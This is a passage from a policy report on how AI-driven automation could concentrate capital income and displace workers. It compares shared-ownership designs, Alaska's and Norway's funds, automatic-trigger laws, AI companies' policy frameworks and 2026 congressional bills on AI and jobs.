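|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 51% | 43% | 28% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 38% | 33% | 24% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 3% | 11% | 26% |

A small fund would do a lot for people who own no shares, but it would barely change how much the richest receive.

### Would capital keep concentrating?

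The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated machines, there were too few workers to use them all, so returns fell and wages rose. But robots could use the extra machines, so under full automation the largest fortunes could keep growing.

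Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving would push the coefficient above 0.95. Suppose two people without wages each own $100 of capital that earns 10 percent a year. One spends 2 percent of their capital each year and the other spends 9 percent. After thirty years, the first has about $1,000 and the second has about $135.

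Barnett and colleagues expected home ownership to protect many families. Trammell and Patel doubt it, because an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Land might become valuable, but most of a house's price is for the building or for being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

They conclude that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances most and top up small ones, because people care less about what their heirs will have than about their own future spending.

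The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal, but thinks it would approach 100 percent only under extreme conditions. Unless machines replaced people perfectly, investors would have to keep finding new machines worth buying, no matter how many already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, it has to earn 33 percent a year.

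This may slow investment less than it seems. A chip loses value quickly when next year's chip does more for the same price, so a company that only replaces its old chips still gains computing power. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls as the amount of compute grows. But Albrecht is right that somebody has to keep paying for the compute, and Trammell and Patel don't show that this would go on indefinitely.

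Like the Cato Institute, Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a capital tax for as long as they earned wages.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the argument rests on unstated assumptions that people will still own the capital and that very powerful AI systems will respect their property. If both assumptions hold, he doesn't mind if someone else owns a galaxy as long as everyone lives well, which a very small tax could pay for. His first point applies to UBC too, since the value of a share depends on courts enforcing ownership.

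The case for UBC doesn't depend on an endless spiral, though. If wages disappeared tomorrow and ownership never changed again, the half of Americans who together own just 1 percent of shares would have to live on those shares, the value of their homes, and any transfers.

### Designs for shared ownership

| Design | Where the shares come from | Who controls them | Can people sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
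| Sovereign wealth fund | The government buys them or takes them as tax | Fund managers or a public commission | No |
| Personal claims on such a fund | The same | The fund | No, or only in set circumstances |
| Personal investment accounts | The government buys them for each person | Each person | Yes, perhaps with a penalty |
| Windfall clause | None; a company promises part of any enormous profit | The company's existing owners | There is nothing to sell |

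**Sovereign wealth funds.** A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The simplest way to start one is to borrow money to buy shares, which Dynan and colleagues call a leveraged bet. If the United States borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and its shares returned 7 percent, it would gain $30 billion a year, or less than $100 a person. If the shares fell by 30 percent, it would lose $300 billion.

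Taking shares as tax avoids the debt. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or about $1,000 a person, according to WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026). A fund would need about $100 trillion to pay everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate.

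Two weeks later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake. President Trump had also spoken of making the public partners in the industry.

A fund's managers can try to influence companies or just collect the dividends. Quartz (2026) reports that under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate would vote the shares against decisions it thought harmful to ordinary Americans. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. But a government that owns half of an AI company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie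 Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would also have a reason never to let the company fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public shareholder for this protection. The government would reduce the conflict if it instead held a small stake in every large company through managers who don't vote, but it would lose its influence over those companies.

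**Individual accounts.** Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, people would receive claims on a public fund at birth, which they could not sell or borrow against, and convert them into a pension in old age. In the other, people would receive shares in an index fund at 18 and could sell them freely. Claims that can't be sold or borrowed against would not help someone who lost a job at 35 unless they also paid a yearly dividend.

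Growiec and colleagues warn that UBC would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their shares. Someone who needed an operation might sell, perhaps cheaply, to someone with money to spare. People who sell everything today can save again from their wages, but without wages they and their children would have no way to rebuild their savings. A ban on selling would also have to cover loans, or people could sign away their future dividends and end up in the same position.

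But a complete ban would stop people from using their wealth in an emergency. Dynan and colleagues suggest letting them cash in claims after certain life events. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed another compromise, in which people would receive coupons that they could move between mutual funds but never exchange for money. Growiec and colleagues count his proposal as a forerunner of UBC.

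A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its gains widely if AI makes it extraordinarily profitable. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, see this as insurance that needs no new tax. For example, a company might promise a fifth of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. If it then earned $3 trillion in a year, it would pay $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world.

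Such a promise is easy to make while the windfall seems unlikely, and it binds only the companies that made it. A company could also keep its reported profit below the threshold by reinvesting its income. Windfall clauses are therefore useful alongside the other designs but a poor substitute for them.

### What Alaska and Norway built

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Both places turned oil into a lasting stock of financial assets.

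| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | The government's income from oil and gas |
| Approximate value in 2025 | $80 billion | $2 trillion |
| Approximate value per resident | $110,000 | $350,000 |
| Who receives the returns | The state budget and, through a dividend, each resident | The national budget |

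Norway's government aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of its sovereign wealth fund a year, so that the fund can last indefinitely. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Norwegians receive no personal dividend, but the money helps pay for their public services.

Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American, less than a fifth of what Alaska's fund holds per resident. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are too different from the industries behind funds like Alaska's and Norway's for the comparison to work. Alaska and Norway already had rights to their oil, and an oilfield cannot move abroad. Private investors own AI companies, whose value depends on engineers and new investment that could go elsewhere.

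Norway also reduced its risk by exchanging oil money for shares in thousands of companies. A fund that held only AI companies would concentrate its risk. Korinek and Lockwood point out that its returns would be modest if AI stalled, but people would also need less help then. If competition instead made AI cheap, as in one of Price and Suresh's cases, AI developers would earn little profit and the fund would have little money just when people needed it. A fund that owned part of every large company would be safer.

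### Shares compared with a tax

In principle, UBC and a basic income funded by a capital tax can pay people the same amount. If companies earn $100 and the public owns a fifth of them, it receives $20, as it would from a 20 percent tax on their profits. The two policies differ in how they affect investment and in how easily companies and politicians can undo them.

A public stake affects new investment like a cash-flow tax. The public pays its share of the cost and takes its share of the income, so private owners earn the same return as before. This largely answers Albrecht's objection to capital taxes, provided investors believe the government won't take more shares later. A founder who expects the government to take half of any successful company will treat that as a 50 percent tax.

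Shares also make avoidance harder. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes, but as Dynan and colleagues observe, they do so to pay their shareholders more. If the public is a shareholder, it gets part of whatever the companies save.

Growiec and colleagues say UBC payments would rise automatically with the capital stock, but that is true only if the public keeps its share of the total. Suppose a fund starts with half of all capital, which earns 10 percent a year. If the fund pays out 5 percent of its capital each year and private owners spend 2 percent of theirs, the fund's share falls to 36 percent after twenty years. To stay at half, it would have to pay out less or take more shares, and taking more shares would bring back the fear of future taxes.

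Shared ownership would probably be harder to repeal than a tax. A narrow majority can cut a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues expect larger legal and political obstacles to giving up public shares. They also think people may regard dividends as their own income rather than as redistribution. Alaska's experience supports only part of this. The state's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, which has lasted half a century. But the constitution doesn't protect the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help with a budget deficit. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back, but they are also the easiest to sell.

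### Private firms and the definition of an AI company

A fund that buys shares on the stock market may miss the fastest growth of successful start-ups, which typically happens before they list their shares. The gains from that growth go mainly to founders, early employees and private investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute the rise partly to the growing value of secret technology, which large investors can inspect before buying but small ones can't.

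A public fund could invest in start-ups, but it would make some embarrassing losses, and politicians might steer money to their friends. Taking shares in start-ups as tax works better. A government that takes 10 percent of a company's shares doesn't have to work out what the company is worth, which a wealth tax would require. But it would need rules to stop the owners from giving it a special class of shares with fewer rights.

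Deciding which companies must pay is harder. Sanders's bill sets the threshold at $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Quartz. A company that crossed it would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock, so companies near the threshold would have a strong reason to relabel or split up their business. Because the tax takes stock in the whole company, it would also take half of any business unrelated to AI. Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for the fund implies companies worth about $14 trillion, while Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at $850 billion. Much of the fund would therefore probably come from large technology companies with many other products.

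An AI fund might also miss the main gains from AI. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever it makes more valuable. Railways, for example, enriched people who shipped goods more than they enriched railway companies. If AI lets a supermarket chain run without staff, the chain may gain more than the company whose AI it uses. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Garman that avoids this problem by having all large firms in every industry contribute part of their market value to a public fund.

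### Countries that own little of the capital

National ownership does little for a country whose companies and machines belong to foreigners. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and techniques that made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who pointed out in 2021 that this source of growth would end once machines could replace workers. A country's income relative to others would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

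Suppose a shirt takes $2 of labour to sew in Bangladesh and $10 in Ohio, and costs $1 to ship. Bangladesh can undercut Ohio by $7. If a robot can sew the shirt for $1.50 in either place, making it in Ohio is cheaper because there is no shipping cost. Bangladesh loses the wages and the dollars it spends on fuel, medicine and machinery. The same could happen to a call centre in Manila, and moving that work wouldn't require building a factory.

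Poor countries could still get robots, but the profits might go to foreign owners. If a country produces 100, of which 20 is wages and 80 is capital income, and foreigners own three-quarters of the capital, residents receive only 40, made up of 20 in wages and 20 in capital income. A fund that took half of the residents' capital would have 10 to distribute. Growiec and colleagues add that foreign ownership can make a country look more equal, because its richest owners live elsewhere, even as its residents become poorer overall.

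Taking shares from foreign companies would be difficult, since their headquarters and sometimes all their machines are beyond the government's reach. Minerals and oil would help some countries, but natural resources provide only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

A country can instead buy foreign shares in advance. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund owns part of nearly every large listed company that might profit from AI. Poor countries have much less to invest. If a country with an income of $2,000 a person invested 2 percent of that income each year and earned a 7 percent annual return, it would have about $1,600 a person after twenty years. Paying out 4 percent of the fund each year would give each person $66. If AI then made the shares ten times as valuable, the annual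 payout would be about a third of what people used to earn.

### Sharing ownership across borders

Sanders defended his bill by saying that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", yet the bill would pay dividends only to Americans. If everyone in the world shared the dividends, each person would get a little over $40 a year. That is far too little to replace a wage, but the payment would grow if AI companies grew.

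Garman suggests tying companies' contributions to their sales in each country. If a company worth $1 trillion had to contribute 10 percent of its stock and made 1 percent of its sales in Kenya, a Kenyan fund would receive shares worth $1 billion. Kenya could make this a condition of selling there, even if it hosted none of the company's machines. But the poorest countries buy the least, so they would get the smallest stakes. A company could also respond by no longer selling in the country.

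A windfall clause could name everyone in the world as a beneficiary, but it would depend on a few companies keeping their word. The permit scheme that Growiec and colleagues discuss would pay a "Citizen's Dividend". Making that dividend global would require the countries with the most chips to agree to give away much of the revenue.

The amounts needed could be small compared with the gains. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If AI raised it tenfold, 1 percent of the new total would provide $3,000 a year for each of the poorest four billion people. Trammell and Patel nonetheless consider large transfers between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax. Foreign voters would have to approve the transfers year after year. Shares that a poor country already owned would keep paying without that approval, as long as the countries where the companies are based respected its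 ownership.

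## Whether governments would act, and whether they can wait

Taxes on capital, basic incomes and public shares all need a legislature to adopt them and later legislatures to keep them. Walter Reuther and his colleagues thought in 1966 that politics was the main obstacle, and it may be again. Optimistic writers expect governments to act once job losses are obvious. Others fear that some remedies take too long to set up if governments wait until then, or that people without work will have lost the power to demand them.

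### The case for waiting

Nobody knows yet whom AI will put out of work, so early help may go to the wrong people. If Congress had acted on Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning about radiologists and paid them to retrain, it would have spent the money on an occupation that kept growing. Martha Gimbel uses this example in The Argument and warns that a programme for today's young graduates could miss the mid-career workers who turn out to need it. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," she writes. She would fix unemployment insurance instead, because it pays people in any occupation.

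Bruenig thinks governments don't need new ideas either. He separates AI's direct effects, such as students using it to cheat, from its effects on who gets the income. The direct effects are hard to predict, and each will probably need its own remedy. But unequal income is an old problem, and he expects ordinary social democratic policies to "work perfectly fine". This argument for waiting is stronger in countries that already have such policies. The United States would have to pass many of them first, and Bruenig calls its policymaking "deeply impoverished".

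Job losses also make voters want the government to act. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall cites estimates that each one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise would have been enough for Donald Trump to lose the 2024 election. The parents, neighbours and friends of people who lose their jobs change their votes too.

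Hall expects a real backlash once unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. Until then, politicians have little reason to hurry. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of Americans said in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that protecting workers in the age of AI was very or extremely important. But when Fox News asked voters in the spring to name the country's most important issue, no more than 1 percent mentioned AI.

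Hall's estimates come mostly from times when output fell as unemployment rose, but with AI, output might boom while people lost their jobs. He points out that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt rich people too, whereas owners of AI would be richer and better able to resist similar policies. Angry voters might also demand whatever idea was most readily available, such as a ban on new data centres, which would do little for someone who had already lost a job.

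### What Congress did in 2020

The pandemic shows how fast a government can send money. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0, and it became law on March 27, 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. It cost about $2 trillion, or a tenth of that year's output. Most adults got $1,200, and the first payments reached bank accounts in mid-April. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and opened them to gig workers and the self-employed.

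The unemployment payments went much less smoothly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), many states' old computer systems were overwhelmed by the number of claims, took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Congress chose a flat $600 a week largely because many of those systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage. Someone who had earned $800 a week and normally qualified for $400 therefore got $1,000, a quarter more than the lost pay.

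The extra $600 ended in July 2020, when unemployment was still about 10 percent. Congress did not agree on a smaller supplement until late December. More than six years after the CARES Act, senators are still drafting reforms to unemployment insurance. Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) calls the emergency programmes vital but notes that they did nothing to fix the system's underlying problems.

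Agreement was also unusually easy during the pandemic. Unemployment rose by about ten percentage points in a single month, the cause was obvious, and the people who lost their jobs were not to blame. Most politicians expected the emergency to be short, so they could borrow the money instead of raising taxes. Replacing wages for good would require a permanent tax, and the people who paid it would know it was permanent.

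Washington responded very differently to imports from China, which did their damage slowly and in particular places. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy debate began only after the harm had become deeply entrenched. If AI's effects arrive in the same way, the economy will absorb them more easily, but Congress may also find them easier to ignore. People have argued for four years about why employers hire fewer young programmers, which suggests that this danger is real.

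### What takes years to build

Waiting costs more for some policies than for others.

| Measure | Time before it helps many people | Cost if mass job losses never come |
|---|---|---|
| A large UBI | Weeks, if the government borrows at first | More than $5 trillion a year for as long as it runs |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Months in states with old computer systems | Small, because only people without jobs claim them |
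| Better payment systems and job data | Years | Modest, and they would help in any recession |
| Public shares or personal investment accounts | Decades | The risk that the shares lose value |

A large UBI is therefore a good policy to design now and adopt later, but a fund should start early because it needs time to grow. At 7 percent a year, a $1,000 deposit grows to about $1,400 after five years and $7,600 after thirty. Cheng and Schaal cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who would start experimenting with universal basic capital now because spreading ownership would take several decades even in the most ambitious cases.

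Payment systems are a stronger reason to hurry, because job losses may come suddenly. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A state cannot replace its computers that quickly. They also point to Germany, where employers can cut everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany was the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme already existed, so Germany could use it at once.

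Dynan and colleagues worry that waiting could remove some choices, because the owners of capital would gain influence along with income. They suggest that Congress start small, for example by reviving a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance and beginning modest public purchases of shares. It would be easier to expand such programmes in an emergency than to create them. If the emergency never came, the programmes would still help people who lost jobs for other reasons, and the financial risk would be limited.

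### If the state no longer needs workers

All of this assumes that voters could still make governments help them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt it in TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* They argue that workers won higher wages and the 40-hour week because the economy depended on them. With AGI, companies would not need people to make profits and governments would not need their taxes. Drago and Laine call the result the "Intelligence Curse", in which powerful organisations would lose their reasons to invest in people, much as some oil-rich governments have.

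*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. Rulers have needed taxpayers, but also soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI gradually took over these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned it. Drift in one area could also speed up drift in the others. For example, companies that no longer employed people could use their profits to shape the law.

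The models of full automation give some idea of how much bargaining power workers would lose. Suppose everyone goes on strike in an economy where people and compute can do the same work.

| Workers' contribution | Compute's contribution | Output lost in a general strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Workers would keep far more power if a few essential tasks still required them. In Jones and Tonetti's example, where people do the last 5 percent of tasks, a complete strike would stop nearly all production. That power would collapse once machines could do those tasks, so workers' best chance to win lasting rights may come shortly before then.

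**The comparison with oil.** A government that gets its money from oil can pay for its army and officials without persuading anyone to pay tax. Many such governments are autocratic, but political scientists disagree about whether oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

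Norway is the best-known counterexample. When it struck oil in 1969, it already had a long-established democracy, independent courts and strong unions, and it used the money to build a fund for the whole country. This suggests that a state can become rich without its workers' help and still serve them if good institutions come first. But Norway has continued to need its workers, because taxes on their work and spending still pay for most public services. Drawing 3 percent a year from the fund provides about $10,500 per resident. Norway therefore does not show what would happen if a government did not need workers.

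The Gulf monarchies of Kuwait and Qatar depend little on taxing their citizens, yet they give them free health care and well-paid public jobs. This counts against the worst version of the curse, in which governments abandon people they don't need. But the rulers decide how much to give and who counts as a citizen, and the migrants who do most of the work are largely excluded from these benefits.

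One reply is that people in modern democracies keep the vote when they lose their jobs. American pensioners pay little payroll tax and cannot usefully strike, yet Social Security and Medicare are among the best-protected programmes in the federal budget. If people who had lost their jobs to AI voted as pensioners do, governments would find them very hard to ignore, especially once they were a majority.

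The comparison has limits. Dynan and colleagues attribute much of this protection to the belief that retired people earned their benefits by working, and the workers who fund those benefits expect to retire too. Working people also had to fight for many of the voting rights that now protect everyone. Such rights can survive when a minority stops working, but no country has tested whether they would survive if nearly everyone did.

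Sharing would at least be cheap for the owners if AI greatly increased output. Dynan and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". The warning is sensible while mobs and majorities can still threaten the rich, but it would carry less weight if machines also did the policing.

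The Intelligence Curse therefore gives a serious reason to settle people's rights to income before AGI arrives. It does not show that redistribution would fail, because the owners would first have to win elections or abolish them to block it. Drago and Laine would rather not depend on a UBI "that might never come". They want people to own and control AI tools, and governments to strengthen democracy while they still need workers.

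### Laws that take effect automatically

A government unsure what AI will do could pass a law now that takes effect only under certain conditions. Dynan and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers could start when unemployment stays above a set level, and that the government could start buying company shares when capital's share of income rises above a set level.

For example, Congress could tax half of any capital income above 40 percent of national output. The table applies this rule to an economy that starts with output of 100 and wages of 60.

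| Output | Capital income | Amount above 40% of output | Tax raised | Transfer that restores wages to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 88 | 44 | 22 | 38 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 60 |

The tax costs nothing if AI changes little, and it raises more than enough if output doubles. It raises too little only if AI replaces workers without adding much to output.

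Unemployment figures come out every month and most people understand them, but they can leave out much of the harm. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, AI permanently displaces 6 percent of workers, but the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points because many of them leave the labour force. From today's 4 percent, the rate would reach 6 percent, too low to set off most of the triggers now under discussion. Unemployment might not rise at all if people kept working for falling pay, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

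The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would show job losses but not falling pay. Average pay can mislead, since it rises when the worst-paid workers lose their jobs. The labour share would show falling pay, but statisticians publish it later and often revise it. A good law would probably use two or three of these measures and let any one of them trigger the payments.

The United States already has one such law. Since 1970, its Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the extensions can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency ones as well. Anthropic would make the extensions automatic and uniform across states.

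A later Congress could repeal an automatic law before it took effect. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend even though a formula set its size. But with the law in place, opponents of redistribution would have to pass a bill rather than just block one, and they would have to do so just as millions of people were about to receive the money.

### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's June 2026 framework sorts policies by how high unemployment has risen.

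| Unemployment | What Anthropic suggests governments do |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Give people investment accounts, partly funded with AI companies' shares; offer wage insurance and training grants; reward firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Extend unemployment benefits automatically; pay people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job; regulate how fast firms displace workers |
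| Above past peaks | Replace lost incomes for longer, moving towards the same payment for everyone; find new taxes; pay for more work in care and education |

Unusually for a company that sells AI, Anthropic says it would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, as long as they apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. It also warns that some early measures could do harm later. For example, tax credits for keeping staff might tie income more closely to jobs just when people need income that doesn't depend on having a job.

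The plan is least specific about its highest level, where the problem is largest. Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that level and only lists candidates such as UBI, public funds and taxes on computing. Its recommendations assume AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so they are not a plan for AGI. Support for people who can't find a first job would begin only at about 10 percent unemployment, although young job seekers are the group AI already seems to be hurting.

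Anthropic's own commitments are modest. It promises to be specific about its proposals, fund research on them and revise them as evidence comes in. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but names no amount. It shares data on how people use its model Claude, and wants governments to require all AI developers to report such data.

OpenAI published its proposals in April 2026. According to Hall, they include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start, and a tax on robots. Sam Altman compared the package to the reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

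Hall, writing a month before Anthropic's framework appeared, thinks such plans cannot work. He argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and populist movements were demanding something more radical. To Hall, a plan from the companies causing the disruption looks like a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. He also expects people who have lost their jobs to ask for far more than a shorter working week, including a say over whether employers may automate.

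He is probably right that the public would not accept a bargain written by AI companies, but a legislature can still adopt good ideas from their proposals. Hall wants experts to work out policies in advance, and AI companies to help measure job losses and commit to sharing profits if unemployment passes a set level. Anthropic's framework supports better measurement and ties its recommendations for governments to the unemployment level, but it does not bind Anthropic to pay anything at any level.

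### Bills on AI and jobs

In May 2026, Hall could find no state or federal bill that prepared for displacement on the scale AI companies were predicting. Most state bills on AI and work dealt with employee monitoring or automated hiring and firing. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills that go further.

| Sponsor | Where the money would come from | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
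| Senator Ron Wyden (October) | A separate tax on data centres | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, an allowance for other jobseekers, and income during retraining |
| Senator Mark Kelly (September) | Taxes on technology companies | A trust fund for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net |
| Representative Greg Casar (August) | A tax on AI tokens | Jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
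| Representative Sam Liccardo (June) | The federal budget, through tax credits | Rewards for companies that train and hire workers |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (June) | Half the stock of the largest AI companies | A public fund that pays dividends |

Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to what Gimbel recommends. It would make every state offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and replace at least 75 percent of a worker's former pay, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average is $1,200 a week, the cap would be at least $800. Someone who had earned $800 a week would get at least $600, where many states now pay about $400. A programmer who had earned $2,000 a week would get at least $800, but that is only 40 percent of their former pay.

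Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake. The number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by more than 7 million first. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the new jobseeker's allowance would also cover gig workers. States would have until January 2028 to meet the new minimum standards, which shows how long even changing an existing programme can take.

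Kelly and Casar rely more on new taxes. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes Kelly's bill as part of the Democrats' attempt to find a clear position on AI. Jason Goldman, a former White House official who supports the bill, says in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that he helped build internet platforms and "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did".

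Casar wants the token tax partly to slow job losses. He argues in The American Prospect that it would be practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the jobs the tax would fund, which include the care work that Dynan and colleagues consider most suitable for a public programme. But a token tax could lose its base just when more people needed those jobs.

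Four of the five sponsors are Democrats, and the fifth, Sanders, is an independent who sits with them. Collecting more data on how AI affects work has wider support. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that one senator from each side is pressing for it. Laws that take effect automatically would also depend on such data.

State legislatures are also acting, but Brookings calls the overall result "a soup, not a plan". The state policies it describes range from requiring that a person be involved in automated decisions to a "right to retraining".

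Meanwhile, a Trump administration proposal would make unemployment benefits harder to claim. In November 2026, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed that states require at least five job-search activities a week, or the equivalent. Someone out of work for 26 weeks would have to complete at least 130 activities. The requirement may speed up hiring when employers are short of staff, but would do little good if AI made jobs scarce.

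Blake said in October that Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Any new law will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.
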